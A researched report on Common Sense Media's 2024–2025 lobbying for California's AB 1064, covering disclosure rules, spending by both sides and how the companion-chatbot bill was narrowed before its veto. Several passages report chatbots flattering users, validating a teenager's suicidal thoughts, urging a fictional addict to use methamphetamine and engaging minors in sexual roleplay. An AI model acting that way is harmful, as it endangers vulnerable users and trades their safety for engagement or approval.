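# Common Sense Media's lobbying for child-safety rules on AI in California, 2024–2025

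## Common Sense Media and how lobbying is disclosed in California

Common Sense Media is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that reviews media for parents, writes lessons on digital life for schools and lobbies for laws to protect children online. In 2025 it led the campaign for AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, a California bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors unless the chatbots met safety conditions. A companion chatbot simulates a sustained, humanlike relationship with its user. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. That month he signed SB 243, another bill on companion chatbots, which centred on disclosure and protocols for responding to suicidal users.

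Organisations that pay lobbyists in California must report the payments every quarter to the Secretary of State, who publishes the reports in a public database called Cal-Access. The reports therefore cover the lobbying over AB 1064, but only in as much detail as the reporting rules require.

### The organisation and its legal arms

James Steyer, a lawyer who had earlier started the advocacy group Children Now, founded Common Sense Media in 2003. He now runs it with co-chief executive Ellen Pack. "We rate, educate, and advocate," Steyer says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids in the Age of AI* (2025). By the group's count, more than 150 million people use its ratings and reviews each year.

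Common Sense Media spent most of its money in 2023 on ratings and education. Its federal filing for that year, GuideStar's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists total expenses of $30.4 million, including $10.6 million for ratings, $7.6 million for education, $3.7 million for advocacy and $0.8 million for research. Expenses grew to $43.6 million in 2024, when revenue was $38.0 million, according to ProPublica's *Common Sense Media*, a digest of the group's tax filings.

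For some years the group did its political work under a second name. Common Sense Media (2015) launched Common Sense Kids Action with more than $20 million in initial funding and described itself as the new body's parent organisation. In *Take Action for Kids' Digital Well-Being* (2018), it called Kids Action "our policy arm". According to the 2023 tax filing, Common Sense Kids Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4) nonprofit that Common Sense Media controls, and the two share paid employees and facilities. Cause IQ's *Common Sense Kids Action*, which draws on tax data, lists no revenue, no employees and $7,629 in expenses for 2023.

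American charities often keep a 501(c)(4) affiliate because a charity under section 501(c)(3), such as Common Sense Media, can lobby only up to a limit. That limit does not seem to have pressed hard here. At its size the group could spend $1 million a year on lobbying before a federal tax applied, and the lobbying schedule in the same filing comes to $376,303. (The schedule is on the 2022 version of the form, so the amount may belong to that year.)

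The lobbyist employer reports for the second half of 2024 are under the name Common Sense Media, so that is the name to search in state disclosure records. Hearing records also support using this name. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers state government, keeps a database with a page for each name. *Common Sense Kids Action* lists a lobbyist who appeared for Kids Action between 2016 and 2018, and *Common Sense Media* lists the lobbyists who testified for the parent organisation in 2026. CalMatters warns that government records have no common identifier for organisations and that its staff judge which entries belong together, so a search under one spelling can miss some entries.

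### Sponsors, authors and lobbyist employers

In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that proposes the bill or leads the campaign for it, and the legislator who carries the bill is its author. In the US Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill. Common Sense Media (2025) announced on 20 February 2025 that it was sponsoring AB 1064, with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as author. A California bill can have more than one sponsor, including public officials. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in August 2025 that it and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, were also sponsoring Bauer-Kahan's AB 56, on warning labels for social media.

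The quarterly lobbying form has no box for sponsorship. Forms Workflow's *Form 635 Report Of Lobbyist Employer And Report Of Lobbying Coalition* defines a lobbyist employer as anyone, other than a lobbying firm, who employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm to influence legislative or administrative action. A lobbyist employer must file every quarter, even if it paid nothing. An organisation that has no lobbyist but spends money to influence state decisions files only for quarters in which that spending reaches $5,000.

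### What a quarterly report contains

Employers file Form 635 by the end of the month after each quarter. The first page lists the bills and agency actions on which the employer lobbied, and shows four lines of payments and a grand total. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's regulator for lobbying and campaign finance, prints a sample form in *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a chapter of its lobbying manual. The sample is for an invented association that lobbied on five bills and one regulation.

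| Line | What belongs in it | Specimen amount |
|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | Wages and reimbursed expenses of lobbyists on staff, for the share of their time spent lobbying | $62,021.04 |
| Lobbying firms | Fees and expenses paid to outside firms for lobbying | $9,000.00 |
| Activity expenses | Meals, receptions and other benefits for officials or their families | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments to influence | Support staff, advertising, grassroots campaigns, overhead, payments to lobbying coalitions | $32,919.12 |
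| Grand total | | $116,556.96 |

The "other payments" line covers the widest range of spending. FPPC's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, the regulation behind the form, requires an employer to include part of the pay of any employee who is not a lobbyist but spends at least a tenth of their working time in a month on lobbying. The employer must also include expenses it would not have incurred without its lobbying. If payments to one payee total $2,500 or more in a quarter, the employer must report the payee's name and address and a code for the purpose of the payments. There are separate codes for advertising, for research and polling, and for public affairs, which includes coalition building and grassroots campaigns.

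The wage figures exclude health and pension contributions, payroll taxes and the ordinary cost of a regular newsletter to members. Dues to a trade association do not count as a member's lobbying payments, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying, so a technology company's report can leave out money that helped pay for a campaign in its interest. If the association employs lobbyists, it reports its own payments.

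Employers also have discretion over how to split mixed costs. For example, if a mailing asks recipients to call their legislators and also carries unrelated material, under the FPPC's manual the filer may split the cost by any reasonable method adopted in good faith.

The organisation lists a bill only if someone from its staff or a firm it hired communicated directly with an official to influence the bill, or was instructed to do so. Bills it only monitored are left out. The regulation does not require an amount, hours or a ranking for each bill. The only breakdown it provides for, between legislative and administrative lobbying, is optional.

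For this reason, nobody can work out from a report what an employer spent on one bill. In the third quarter of 2024, for example, Amazon paid the firm Boot Advocacy $37,500 for work on twelve California bills. That averages $3,125 a bill, but the filing would look the same if one bill had taken nearly all of the firm's time.

Press totals of lobbying spending can leave out much of the money. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million in Q3* (2025) adds up the reports that lobbying firms file on Form 625, which, as the newspaper notes, exclude the wages and expenses of in-house lobbyists. In the FPPC's specimen, payments to firms account for only $9,000 of $116,557, under 8 percent. Common Sense Media has at least one lobbyist with a staff address, so a firm-only count would understate its lobbying spending.

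Enforcement is slow and the fines are small. In the third quarter of 2025, the commission settled three cases over late employer reports from the 2019–2020 session, according to FPPC's *Third Quarter Update 2025* (2025). The penalties were $2,098, $1,800 and $533, the last for the food company Mars.

### The 2024 record

Common Sense Media had worked on AI in the legislative session before it took up AB 1064, though there is little record of that work. The lobbying disclosures compiled with the California Legislature's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* (2024) include two reports by the group, for the third and fourth quarters. Both list the same eight bills: AB 1575, 1831, 2239, 2877 and 3172, and SB 976, 1381 and 1504.

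At least two of these, AB 1831 and SB 1381, dealt with AI. They strengthened the law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and Newsom signed both in September (Common Sense Media, 2024). SB 976, by Senator Nancy Skinner, mattered most to the group. It restricted algorithmic feeds and notifications for minors, and Steyer called it "probably the most important bill" of the year for families (Common Sense Media, 2024). Bauer-Kahan co-authored the bill and presented it on the Assembly floor, where it passed 47 to 4. The partnership behind AB 1064 therefore had at least one recent success, although the filings cannot show how much the lobbying contributed.

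Comparing these two reports with the group's public statements shows that a bill list proves little. Common Sense Media announced its support for SB 976 and for AB 1949, a children's privacy bill, on 29 January 2024 in *Common Sense Supports Protecting Youth from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2024). The compiled filings contain no report from the group for the first half of 2024 that mentions SB 976, and AB 1949 is missing from both of its later lists. These gaps are not improper on their face, because public support is not direct communication with an official, and the rules also let a filer describe its lobbying in words instead of bill numbers.

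It is also unclear why the fourth-quarter list includes SB 976 and the two abuse-material bills, since Newsom had signed SB 976 on 20 September and the other two by the 29th, before the quarter began. Common Sense Media may have lobbied officials on how to implement the new laws, or someone may have copied the previous list. Equality California reported for the same quarter that it had lobbied the state's Department of Justice on SB 976, which explains why its own list includes the bill.

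California's lobbying disclosure form does not require filers to state their position on a bill. Common Sense Media, Meta, Snap and the trade group Chamber of Progress all reported lobbying on SB 976 in the third quarter of 2024, and all four listed only the bill number. Positions have to be found in other sources, such as the California Legislature's committee analyses, one of which names Common Sense Media among the supporters of AB 1064.

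### The partnership with OpenAI

In January 2024, while it was taking up these bills, the group partnered with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to create training and materials for teachers on using AI safely in schools. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that one introductory course was online by July 2025 and more were due that autumn.

Common Sense Media declined to disclose its financial terms with OpenAI. It told The Chronicle of Philanthropy only that OpenAI was one of 21 business distribution partners, a group that also includes cable and streaming companies that license its reviews, and that together they had contributed about $10 million the year before. It did not say how much of that came from OpenAI. The magazine put the $10 million at just under a third of revenue, but it is closer to a quarter of the $38.0 million reported on the 2024 tax return.

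Common Sense Media receives income from technology companies, which raises the concern that it will go easy on them. Steyer says partners know the terms: "We'll work with you on some stuff, but we're also going to criticize you." A spokeswoman added that the group keeps its editorial and advocacy independence. Freed's *How Common Sense Media Hurts Kids* calls the group an industry-funded marketer of social media, citing court documents from a class action against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. That charge concerns social media money, not the OpenAI agreement. The group's sponsorship of a bill as restrictive as AB 1064 is some evidence that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, but outsiders cannot tell whether the OpenAI partnership softened its positions without knowing the agreement's terms.

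### Research as lobbying material

Common Sense Media does its own research and used it to lobby in Sacramento. Its fact sheet on the bill, *AB 1064*, lists resources for legislative staff: risk assessments of chatbots, a survey of teenagers, a poll of California voters and an opinion article by Steyer. The contact on the sheet is Mikey Hothi, who also testifies for the group as a lobbyist.

The survey, *Talk, Trust and Trade-Offs*, asked how and why teenagers use AI companions. Common Sense Media cited its headline results in *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, telling senators that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions and that over half used them regularly. These figures support the claim that a law on companion chatbots would affect a great many children, but they don't estimate how many come to harm. They also depend on how the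 survey defined a companion, since counting general-purpose chatbots would produce higher figures than counting only products sold for friendship or romance.

The same appeal named two teenagers who had died by suicide, Adam Raine, 16, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, and stated as fact that AI had played a part in both deaths. Cases like these can show how badly an exchange with a chatbot may end, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

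The risk assessments are a different kind of evidence. Working with Stanford researchers, the group tested three companion services, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and released the results in May 2025. The fact sheet also links to an assessment of Meta AI. The May report concluded that companions could give dangerous advice, act out sexual scenarios and draw vulnerable young people into unhealthy attachments, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Testers can observe and record dangerous advice and sexual scenarios in their own conversations, but a product test alone cannot establish that a child would form an unhealthy attachment over weeks or months. A tester who sets out to provoke a bad answer also cannot tell how often an ordinary teenager would get one.

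Still, the tests were more relevant to the bill than they would be to an estimate of harm. The final version of AB 1064 depended on whether certain harmful behaviours by a chatbot were foreseeable, and a transcript of the chatbot behaving that way is direct evidence that they were.

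## What each side reported spending

Common Sense Media reported spending a little over $94,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Four technology trade groups that opposed AB 1064 reported a combined total of about $500,000. Both figures cover every bill the groups worked on and run only through the end of June, more than two months before the final votes.

The next spending reports covered July to September, when the lobbying probably peaked. They were due on 31 October, eighteen days after Newsom's veto, according to the schedule in the California Secretary of State's *Lobbying disclosure*.

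### Totals by filer

Lima-Strong (2025) reviewed the state filings for the news site Tech Policy Press and reported the groups' totals in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Wolffe gave a half-year figure for Meta in a Sacramento Bee story, *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money opposing AI*, and The Markup gave one for Google in *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) gave full-year totals for both companies.

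| Filer | Role in the AB 1064 fight | Period | State lobbying, all bills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Sponsor | January–June 2025 | Over $94,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Tech Oversight California | Supporter | January–June 2025 | $1,500 | Lima-Strong |
| TechNet | Opponent | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Chamber of Progress | Opponent | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 | Lima-Strong |
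| CCIA | Opponent | January–June 2025 | $60,000 | Lima-Strong |
| American Innovators Network | Opponent | January–June 2025 | $40,000 | Lima-Strong |
| Google | Listed the bill | 2025, as disclosed by mid-September | Nearly $700,000 | The Markup |
| Google | Listed the bill | All of 2025 | Over $3 million | Daily Journal |
| Meta | Listed the bill | January–June 2025 | $219,800 | Wolffe |
| Meta | Listed the bill | All of 2025 | Nearly $5 million | Daily Journal |

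The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress represent large technology companies. The American Innovators Network is a newer coalition of AI startups, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator.

None of the four articles gives Common Sense Media's state lobbying spending for 2024 or for the second half of 2025, when the bill it sponsored was before the Senate and then the governor. The $376,303 in its federal tax filing can't replace those totals because it predates the bill and covers lobbying at every level of government. The articles also give no state total for OpenAI, although *The United States*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, which studies multinational companies, lists OpenAI among TechNet's members.

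Cal-Access should hold the missing quarters, but the state's only download of its data is a single file of more than four gigabytes. A GitHub project, *cal access lobbyist employers*, automatically collects daily each employer's quarterly totals and the bills it lobbied on, which would make the missing quarters easier to find.

Tech Policy Press shares a funder with one side of this fight. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funds both the site and the Tech Oversight Project, the parent of Tech Oversight California. Lima-Strong disclosed the connection, and anyone can check the figures against the public filings.

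### What the comparison supports

The four trade groups reported spending about five times as much as Common Sense Media. With the half-year figures for Google and Meta, the industry total is about $1.4 million, roughly fifteen times the combined total of the two advocacy groups. The industry total leaves out the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, because Lima-Strong gives no total for its spending.

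The industry had more money for lobbying in Sacramento, but the filings do not show whether it spent more on AB 1064. The trade groups were also working on SB 243 and many other technology bills, while Common Sense Media was trying to pass AB 1064, which it sponsored. If Common Sense Media put nearly all of its $94,000 into AB 1064, the four trade groups would have had to spend about 19 percent of their combined total on the bill to match it in the first half of the year.

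Company totals are even harder to tie to the bill. Google and Meta both listed AB 1064, but the form has no place to state a position, and The Markup found that Google does not disclose its position on some bills while paying groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence them. The nearly $700,000 also covered lobbying on other bills, including AB 566, the privacy bill the article was about.

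Neither side's half-year total was large for Sacramento. All lobbying employers together reported spending roughly $250 million in the first half of 2024, based on CalMatters' totals for that year.

California Target Book's *California Legislature*, a page of statistics on the 2025–2026 session, estimates spending on individual bills by dividing the payments in each filing evenly among the bills that filing mentions. AB 1064 is not among the top twenty. The twentieth, a bill on teleconferencing by local agencies, has an estimate of $932,710, so the figure for AB 1064, which would include both supporters and opponents, must be lower. Another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, AB 1018 on automated decision systems, ranks third at about $2.27 million.

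Equal division is crude because it treats a company that cared about one bill and merely mentioned thirty others as caring equally about all of them. It can also combine spending on two bills with the same number. SB 54, a bill on court fee waivers, tops the list at $2.9 million, but California Target Book warns that such a total may include lobbying on an older law also called SB 54.

Still, other evidence suggests that AB 1018, the automated-decisions bill, drew more lobbyists. SOMO quotes a witness who counted about a hundred people lobbying on the floor and thought half of them had come to defeat the bill.

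### The rise in company spending late in 2025

Taken at face value, Meta's two figures, $219,800 by June and nearly $5 million by December, imply that it spent almost $4.8 million in the second half of the year, more than twenty times as much as in the first.

The multiple of twenty is valid only if both figures count the same kinds of payment, and neither article makes clear whether they do. Wolffe described the $219,800 as spending on "lobbying activity" without saying whether it included in-house staff, outside firms, payments to other groups or all of these. The amount is a multiple of $100, as lobbying firms' fees often are, so it may cover only outside firms.

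The smaller claim that spending rose has better support. Daily Journal reported big jumps for both Google and Meta in the second half of 2025. Google's own figures also suggest an increase. The public reports available by mid-September ran only to June, so the nearly $700,000 would leave more than $2.3 million for the rest of the year, again if the two counts match.

A company's reported spending can rise that much without the company hiring more lobbyists. Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter early in 2024, according to LAist, and then reported $10.7 million for the third quarter. Most of the increase came from two payments, $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two associations ran television and social media advertisements against a pair of bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism, CalMatters reported. Google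 also lobbied that quarter on AI bills, including one that would have required safety tests of large AI systems, but its total spending is a very poor measure of its interest in AI.

The same could be true of 2025. That summer, besides AB 1064, lawmakers were considering warning labels for social media and transparency rules for large AI companies, and either could account for part of the rise.

### Advertising against the bill

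More is known about the advertising, because Meta publishes a library of the political advertisements on its platforms. Lima-Strong searched it in September 2025 and found that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 advertisements about California politics. Over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064 by name, mostly on the grounds that it would take useful tools away from classrooms. Several others criticized AI "red tape" in general, and dozens more targeted another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen advertisements, all against AB 1064.

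Only part of the $50,000 was therefore spent on this bill. If each advertisement cost about the same, the part aimed at AB 1064 would be around $14,000, or about $24,000 with TechNet's spending included. Spending can vary widely between advertisements, so the true amount could be much higher or lower. The library covers only Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, and leaves out television, mail and advertising on Google. Lima-Strong gives no figure for advertising in favour of the bill.

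Adding these amounts to the full-year lobbying totals could count some spending twice. Those totals include grassroots advertising, so an advertisement that asked viewers to write to their senator could appear in both the advertising library and the advertiser's third-quarter report. The risk is small for the half-year totals, because the three months of advertising began only in late June.

### The claim of $2.5 million in six months

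In its report on the veto, Newsday said technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million lobbying "against the measures" in the first half of the year. It attributed the figure to Tech Oversight California, which was campaigning for AB 1064.

The $2.5 million seems to cover more than lobbying against the two chatbot bills, although a reader could easily take it that way because the story had just mentioned them along with a "slew" of other AI bills. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, later wrote that technology companies had spent at least $2.5 million lobbying Sacramento in the half-year, without tying the figure to any bill, and named the defeat of rules on data centres' energy use as one of their biggest wins.

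$2.5 million is believable as a total for all technology lobbying in the state. Google, Meta and the trade groups account for about $1.4 million, and the other large companies and associations could plausibly account for the remaining $1.1 million. Some of the money might appear twice, once in the report of a company that paid a trade group for a campaign and again in the group's own report.

The figure is unsupported as a total for AB 1064 because the filings do not divide spending by bill. Dividing spending equally among bills gives an estimate for AB 1064 of under $0.94 million for both sides, over a longer period.

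### The claim of $1 million in the last week

At a conference in Sacramento in February 2026, Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies "spent over $1 million hiring new lobbyists trying to fight me" in the last week of the session. Daily Journal quotes her as saying that this was why the bill never reached the governor's desk, but it did reach him and he vetoed it.

She had told Lima-Strong part of this story soon after it happened, in September 2025, complaining that she had never before had "an entity hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute" against her. She mentioned only one entity then and gave no sum of money.

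Daily Journal found the $1 million figure "hard to verify" but concluded from a quick review that she had a point. It looked at Google's and Meta's annual totals, noted that both rose in the second half of the year, and found AB 1064 on both companies' lists of bills. This evidence is consistent with her account, but it doesn't show that any payment was made in that one week in September, that either company hired a new lobbyist, or how much was spent on AB 1064 alone.

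The FPPC's regulation requires employers to state in their quarterly reports how much they paid each lobbying firm, so a firm that appears in Meta's third-quarter report but not its second-quarter report would probably be a new hire. The reports would not show the week Meta hired the firm, and if Meta paid the bill in October, the payment would appear in the fourth-quarter report.

There is reason to doubt the amount. By Capitol Weekly's count, clients in California paid lobbying firms just over $91 million in the third quarter, only 1 percent more than in the second. That is an increase of about $0.9 million for the entire state, so $1 million in new contracts for one fight would have exceeded the whole increase. The amount could still be right if other clients cut back, if the companies paid later or if the new lobbyists went on staff, since the count leaves out in-house pay.

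The other reason is the price of lobbyists. Amazon paid one Sacramento firm $37,500 for a quarter's work in 2024. At that rate, $1 million would hire about 27 firms for three months. Last-minute work may cost more, but reaching Bauer-Kahan's number would take either very high fees or a great many lobbyists.

### Federal lobbying and political donations

Much larger sums were spent during the campaign, but most were unrelated to lobbying the California legislature. Meta spent $19.7 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. It spent another $6.5 million in the fourth quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Its federal spending for the year, about $26 million, was more than five times its California total.

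Election spending is separate from lobbying spending. Wolffe reported that technology companies had launched three super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, backed by a combined $200 million. One was Meta's own committee for California races. State lobbying reports list an employer's contributions to state candidates, but the total for lobbying payments excludes them.

CalMatters (2026) found that companies focused on AI and cryptocurrency spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025. That total includes campaign contributions and donations to nonprofits at lawmakers' request as well as lobbying, so it is not comparable to Common Sense Media's $94,000.

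Campaigners for the bill did not always separate California spending from spending on super PACs and federal lobbying. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, the Tech Oversight Project warned in a newsletter, *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, of a victory that the industry had "spent millions to buy". The amounts listed under California spending total about $550,000, and the millions appear in the passages on super PACs and federal lobbying.

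On the day of the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". That description fits the roughly $8 million in state lobbying that Google and Meta together reported for 2025, but the total covers all their business in Sacramento. Showing that the companies spent millions on AB 1064 alone would require evidence from outside the filings, such as their contracts with lobbyists.

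## What AB 1064 would have required and how it was narrowed

During 2025, AB 1064 changed from a plan for a state board to regulate nearly all AI used by children into a ban on offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably behave in any of six harmful ways. A group that lobbied on the bill in both April and September was therefore dealing with two very different proposals. CalMatters publishes the text of every version and the committees' analyses, which explain some of the changes.

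| Version | Main changes | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Deadlines a year later; a board seat for the AI industry | None |
| 1 May | Attorney general free to sue without a referral from the board | None |
| 23 May | No board, risk levels, audits, labels or registry; a direct ban instead | Cost |
| 17 July | No consent rule for training on children's data | Industry objections |
| 29 August | Narrower definition of a companion chatbot | None |
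| 5 September | Companion chatbots only, under a new definition | Industry objections, according to staff; the state's finances, according to supporters |

### The standards board and its removal

The April version would have created a nine-member LEAD for Kids Standards Board inside a state agency. The governor would have appointed five members, the Speaker of the Assembly two and the Senate Rules Committee two. By January 2028, the board would have had to write rules sorting AI products for children into four levels: prohibited, high, moderate and low risk. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), a staff analysis of this version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the approach to the European Union's AI Act, which also has four levels.

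The prohibited level covered companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt mental health therapy, cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment" or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. It also covered systems that gave children social scores, assessed their emotions, collected their biometric data for most purposes or scraped images of their faces without a parent's consent. Software for grading or disciplining pupils or for targeting advertisements at children was high risk. From July 2028 developers would have had to enter each product in a public registry, label it with its purpose and risk level, report incidents within 30 days and submit to independent audits.

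The bill would have required developers to take reasonable steps to keep children away from products at the prohibited level. A product that was strictly necessary for a child's health or safety would have been classed as high risk instead. The committee's staff therefore concluded that "no AI product is truly banned under the bill."

The agency that was to house the board expected to spend $7.5 million to $15 million a year on it, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 14 May. Fees and penalties might have covered some of that later, but not the start-up costs. On 23 May, the committee passed the bill without the board or anything that depended on it. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, wrote that Bauer-Kahan had accepted the cuts because of "the state's current fiscal challenges". Their letter appears in the Office of Senate Floor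 Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

Cost is the documented reason for removing the board, but opponents had also wanted it removed. The Chamber of Progress objected to giving "9 unelected panelists" power over the industry, and other opponents said the legislature was delegating too much of its authority. Committee staff had replied in April that courts allow such delegation when the law settles the basic policy and gives adequate direction. The analyses do not show how much these objections mattered in May.

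The May version covered far fewer products than the April one but set stricter rules for those it did cover. It would have banned developers from making the listed chatbots and other systems for children, and businesses from using them on children. It also dropped the general exception for health and safety and the 2028 start date.

### The Senate amendments

The next cuts were made in response to industry objections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The May text had two rules on training AI with children's personal information. One allowed it with consent, which had to come from a parent for children under 13 but could come from the children themselves at ages 13 to 15. The other prohibited developers from doing it knowingly or recklessly, even with consent. A coalition of trade groups complained about the "complete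 exclusion" of children's data, because developers gather training data in bulk and cannot review each item.

Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete the consent rule, but the coalition objected to the outright prohibition, which stayed in the bill until September. The coalition was still objecting to it in a letter of 18 August, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025). One of its examples was a parent who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem and gives the child's date of birth.

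On 29 August the Senate Appropriations Committee adopted a definition that counted a system as a companion chatbot only if it maintained a persona that offered companionship or claimed to provide therapy. The committee listed this as the author's amendment and gave no reason for it.

A week later the Senate replaced most of the text, removing the rules on social scores, emotion detection, biometric data and face scraping, the training ban, and the protections for whistleblowers. Tosney's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the final bill by a consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, says the Senate removed provisions that "raised opposition concerns". In their letter, supporters again attributed the changes to the state's finances, but that explanation fits the September changes poorly, because the board had already been removed and the state's Department of Justice estimated its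 own costs at about $500,000 or less.

In its August letter, CCIA had also asked for an exemption for customer-service chatbots, and the September text included one. The letter may not have been the reason, because the drafters based the new definition on a New York law and could have taken the exemption from there.

The September text was in one respect broader than the one it replaced. The earlier definition required a persona offering companionship, so it might not have covered a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. The new definition dropped that requirement, and Tosney writes that it covers general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting humanlike relationship. His example is the version of ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that The New York Times reported on 26 August. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but the only reason Tosney gives is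 consistency with New York.

### The final text

The final bill applied to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, including a government agency. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
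- asking emotion-based questions that the user had not prompted
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The definition left out chatbots that businesses use solely for customer service or internal purposes. It also left out systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Because of the word "solely", a company that promotes one assistant for both homework and conversation could not have relied on the second exclusion.

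An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these behaviours:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
2. offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
3. encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
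4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
6. optimising for engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five

The test concerned what a chatbot might do, so an operator could have broken the law before any child came to harm. Safeguards would have helped an operator only if they made the behaviour unforeseeable. The bill did not specify how unlikely a behaviour had to be to count as unforeseeable. This is a serious gap for language models, because their replies vary and no developer can test every possible conversation.

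The list omits emotional attachment, although it was central to the campaign. In CCIA's *Floor Alert*, a flyer about the May version, the coalition had criticized the term "harmful ongoing emotional attachment" as undefined. The bill's opening findings still described attachment as a danger, but under the final text an operator would not have broken the law merely because a child grew attached to a chatbot.

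The bill defined a child as any California resident under 18. Until the end of 2026, the ban would have applied only if the operator actually knew the user was a child. From 1 January 2027, it would have applied unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was not one. This timetable came from SB 976, the 2024 law on addictive feeds. The bill did not specify what an operator had to do to make that determination.

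The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation, as well as court orders and legal fees. The bill did not say how to count violations. An operator with 1,000 underage users in California would have risked $25 million if each child with access counted as a violation, but only $25,000 if offering the chatbot counted as a single violation.

The bill would also have created a private right of action, allowing lawsuits by injured people as well as by the state. A child who had suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for compensation, punitive damages and legal fees. Earlier in the summer, the text had allowed such suits over any harm from using a covered product, but the final version required the harm to result from a violation of the bill.

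### The supporters' case

Common Sense Media and its allies argued that the harm came from deliberate design. They said that companies build chatbots to simulate intimacy and that children are especially likely to treat a humanlike program as a person. They cited the survey of teenagers' use of AI companions, Common Sense Media's product tests and two lawsuits.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleges that a Character.AI chatbot drew her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, into a sexualised relationship that contributed to his suicide. The *Raine* lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

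*Garcia* supported the bill's original focus, since it concerns a service built around conversations with characters. *Raine* concerns a general-purpose assistant, so it supported the broader definition adopted in September. The bill's findings presented the details of both cases as allegations but then stated as fact that such harms were "the direct result of design choices", which neither lawsuit had established.

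Supporters had stronger evidence that some of the listed behaviours were foreseeable. Tosney cites an experiment in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work. He also notes that OpenAI withdrew part of a 2025 ChatGPT update four days after releasing it because the chatbot had become too flattering. According to the bill's findings, companies have acknowledged that safety measures are less effective in long conversations. A company that had publicly said so would have struggled to argue that it could not foresee such a failure.

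The industry coalition called these fears a "moral panic" in April. It cited a study that found the link between teenagers' technology use and mental health problems had not grown stronger, but acknowledged that no such study had examined chatbots directly. It also pointed to benefits, citing an experiment in which primary-school pupils who discussed books with a deliberately humanlike chatbot valued the reading activity more than a control group did. That result is a reason not to ban every humanlike chatbot, but it is weak evidence of how safe a companion chatbot is for a teenager in distress.

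### The opponents' objections and the replies

Most of the replies to the coalition came from staff of the Assembly privacy committee, who were not neutral because Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee. Some of their replies addressed the April version of the bill and no longer applied to the one that reached the governor.

The coalition's main complaint was that the bill covered far more than companion chatbots. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) told Newsom that most chatbots retain earlier messages and will discuss personal matters if asked. Only unprompted emotional questions could then distinguish companions from other chatbots, and the coalition considered the term "emotion-based" too vague to make that distinction. Tosney, writing about the same text, agrees that the definition covers general-purpose chatbots if they simulate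 a humanlike relationship. The dispute over products like ChatGPT was therefore largely about whether the law should cover them.

The coalition's further claim that the bill would break the models underneath these products is less convincing, because a chatbot that lacked any one of the three defining features would have fallen outside the bill. An operator could have turned off memory between sessions for minors, for example, without retraining the model. A court might still have had to decide whether remembering the start of a single conversation counted as retaining "prior interactions".

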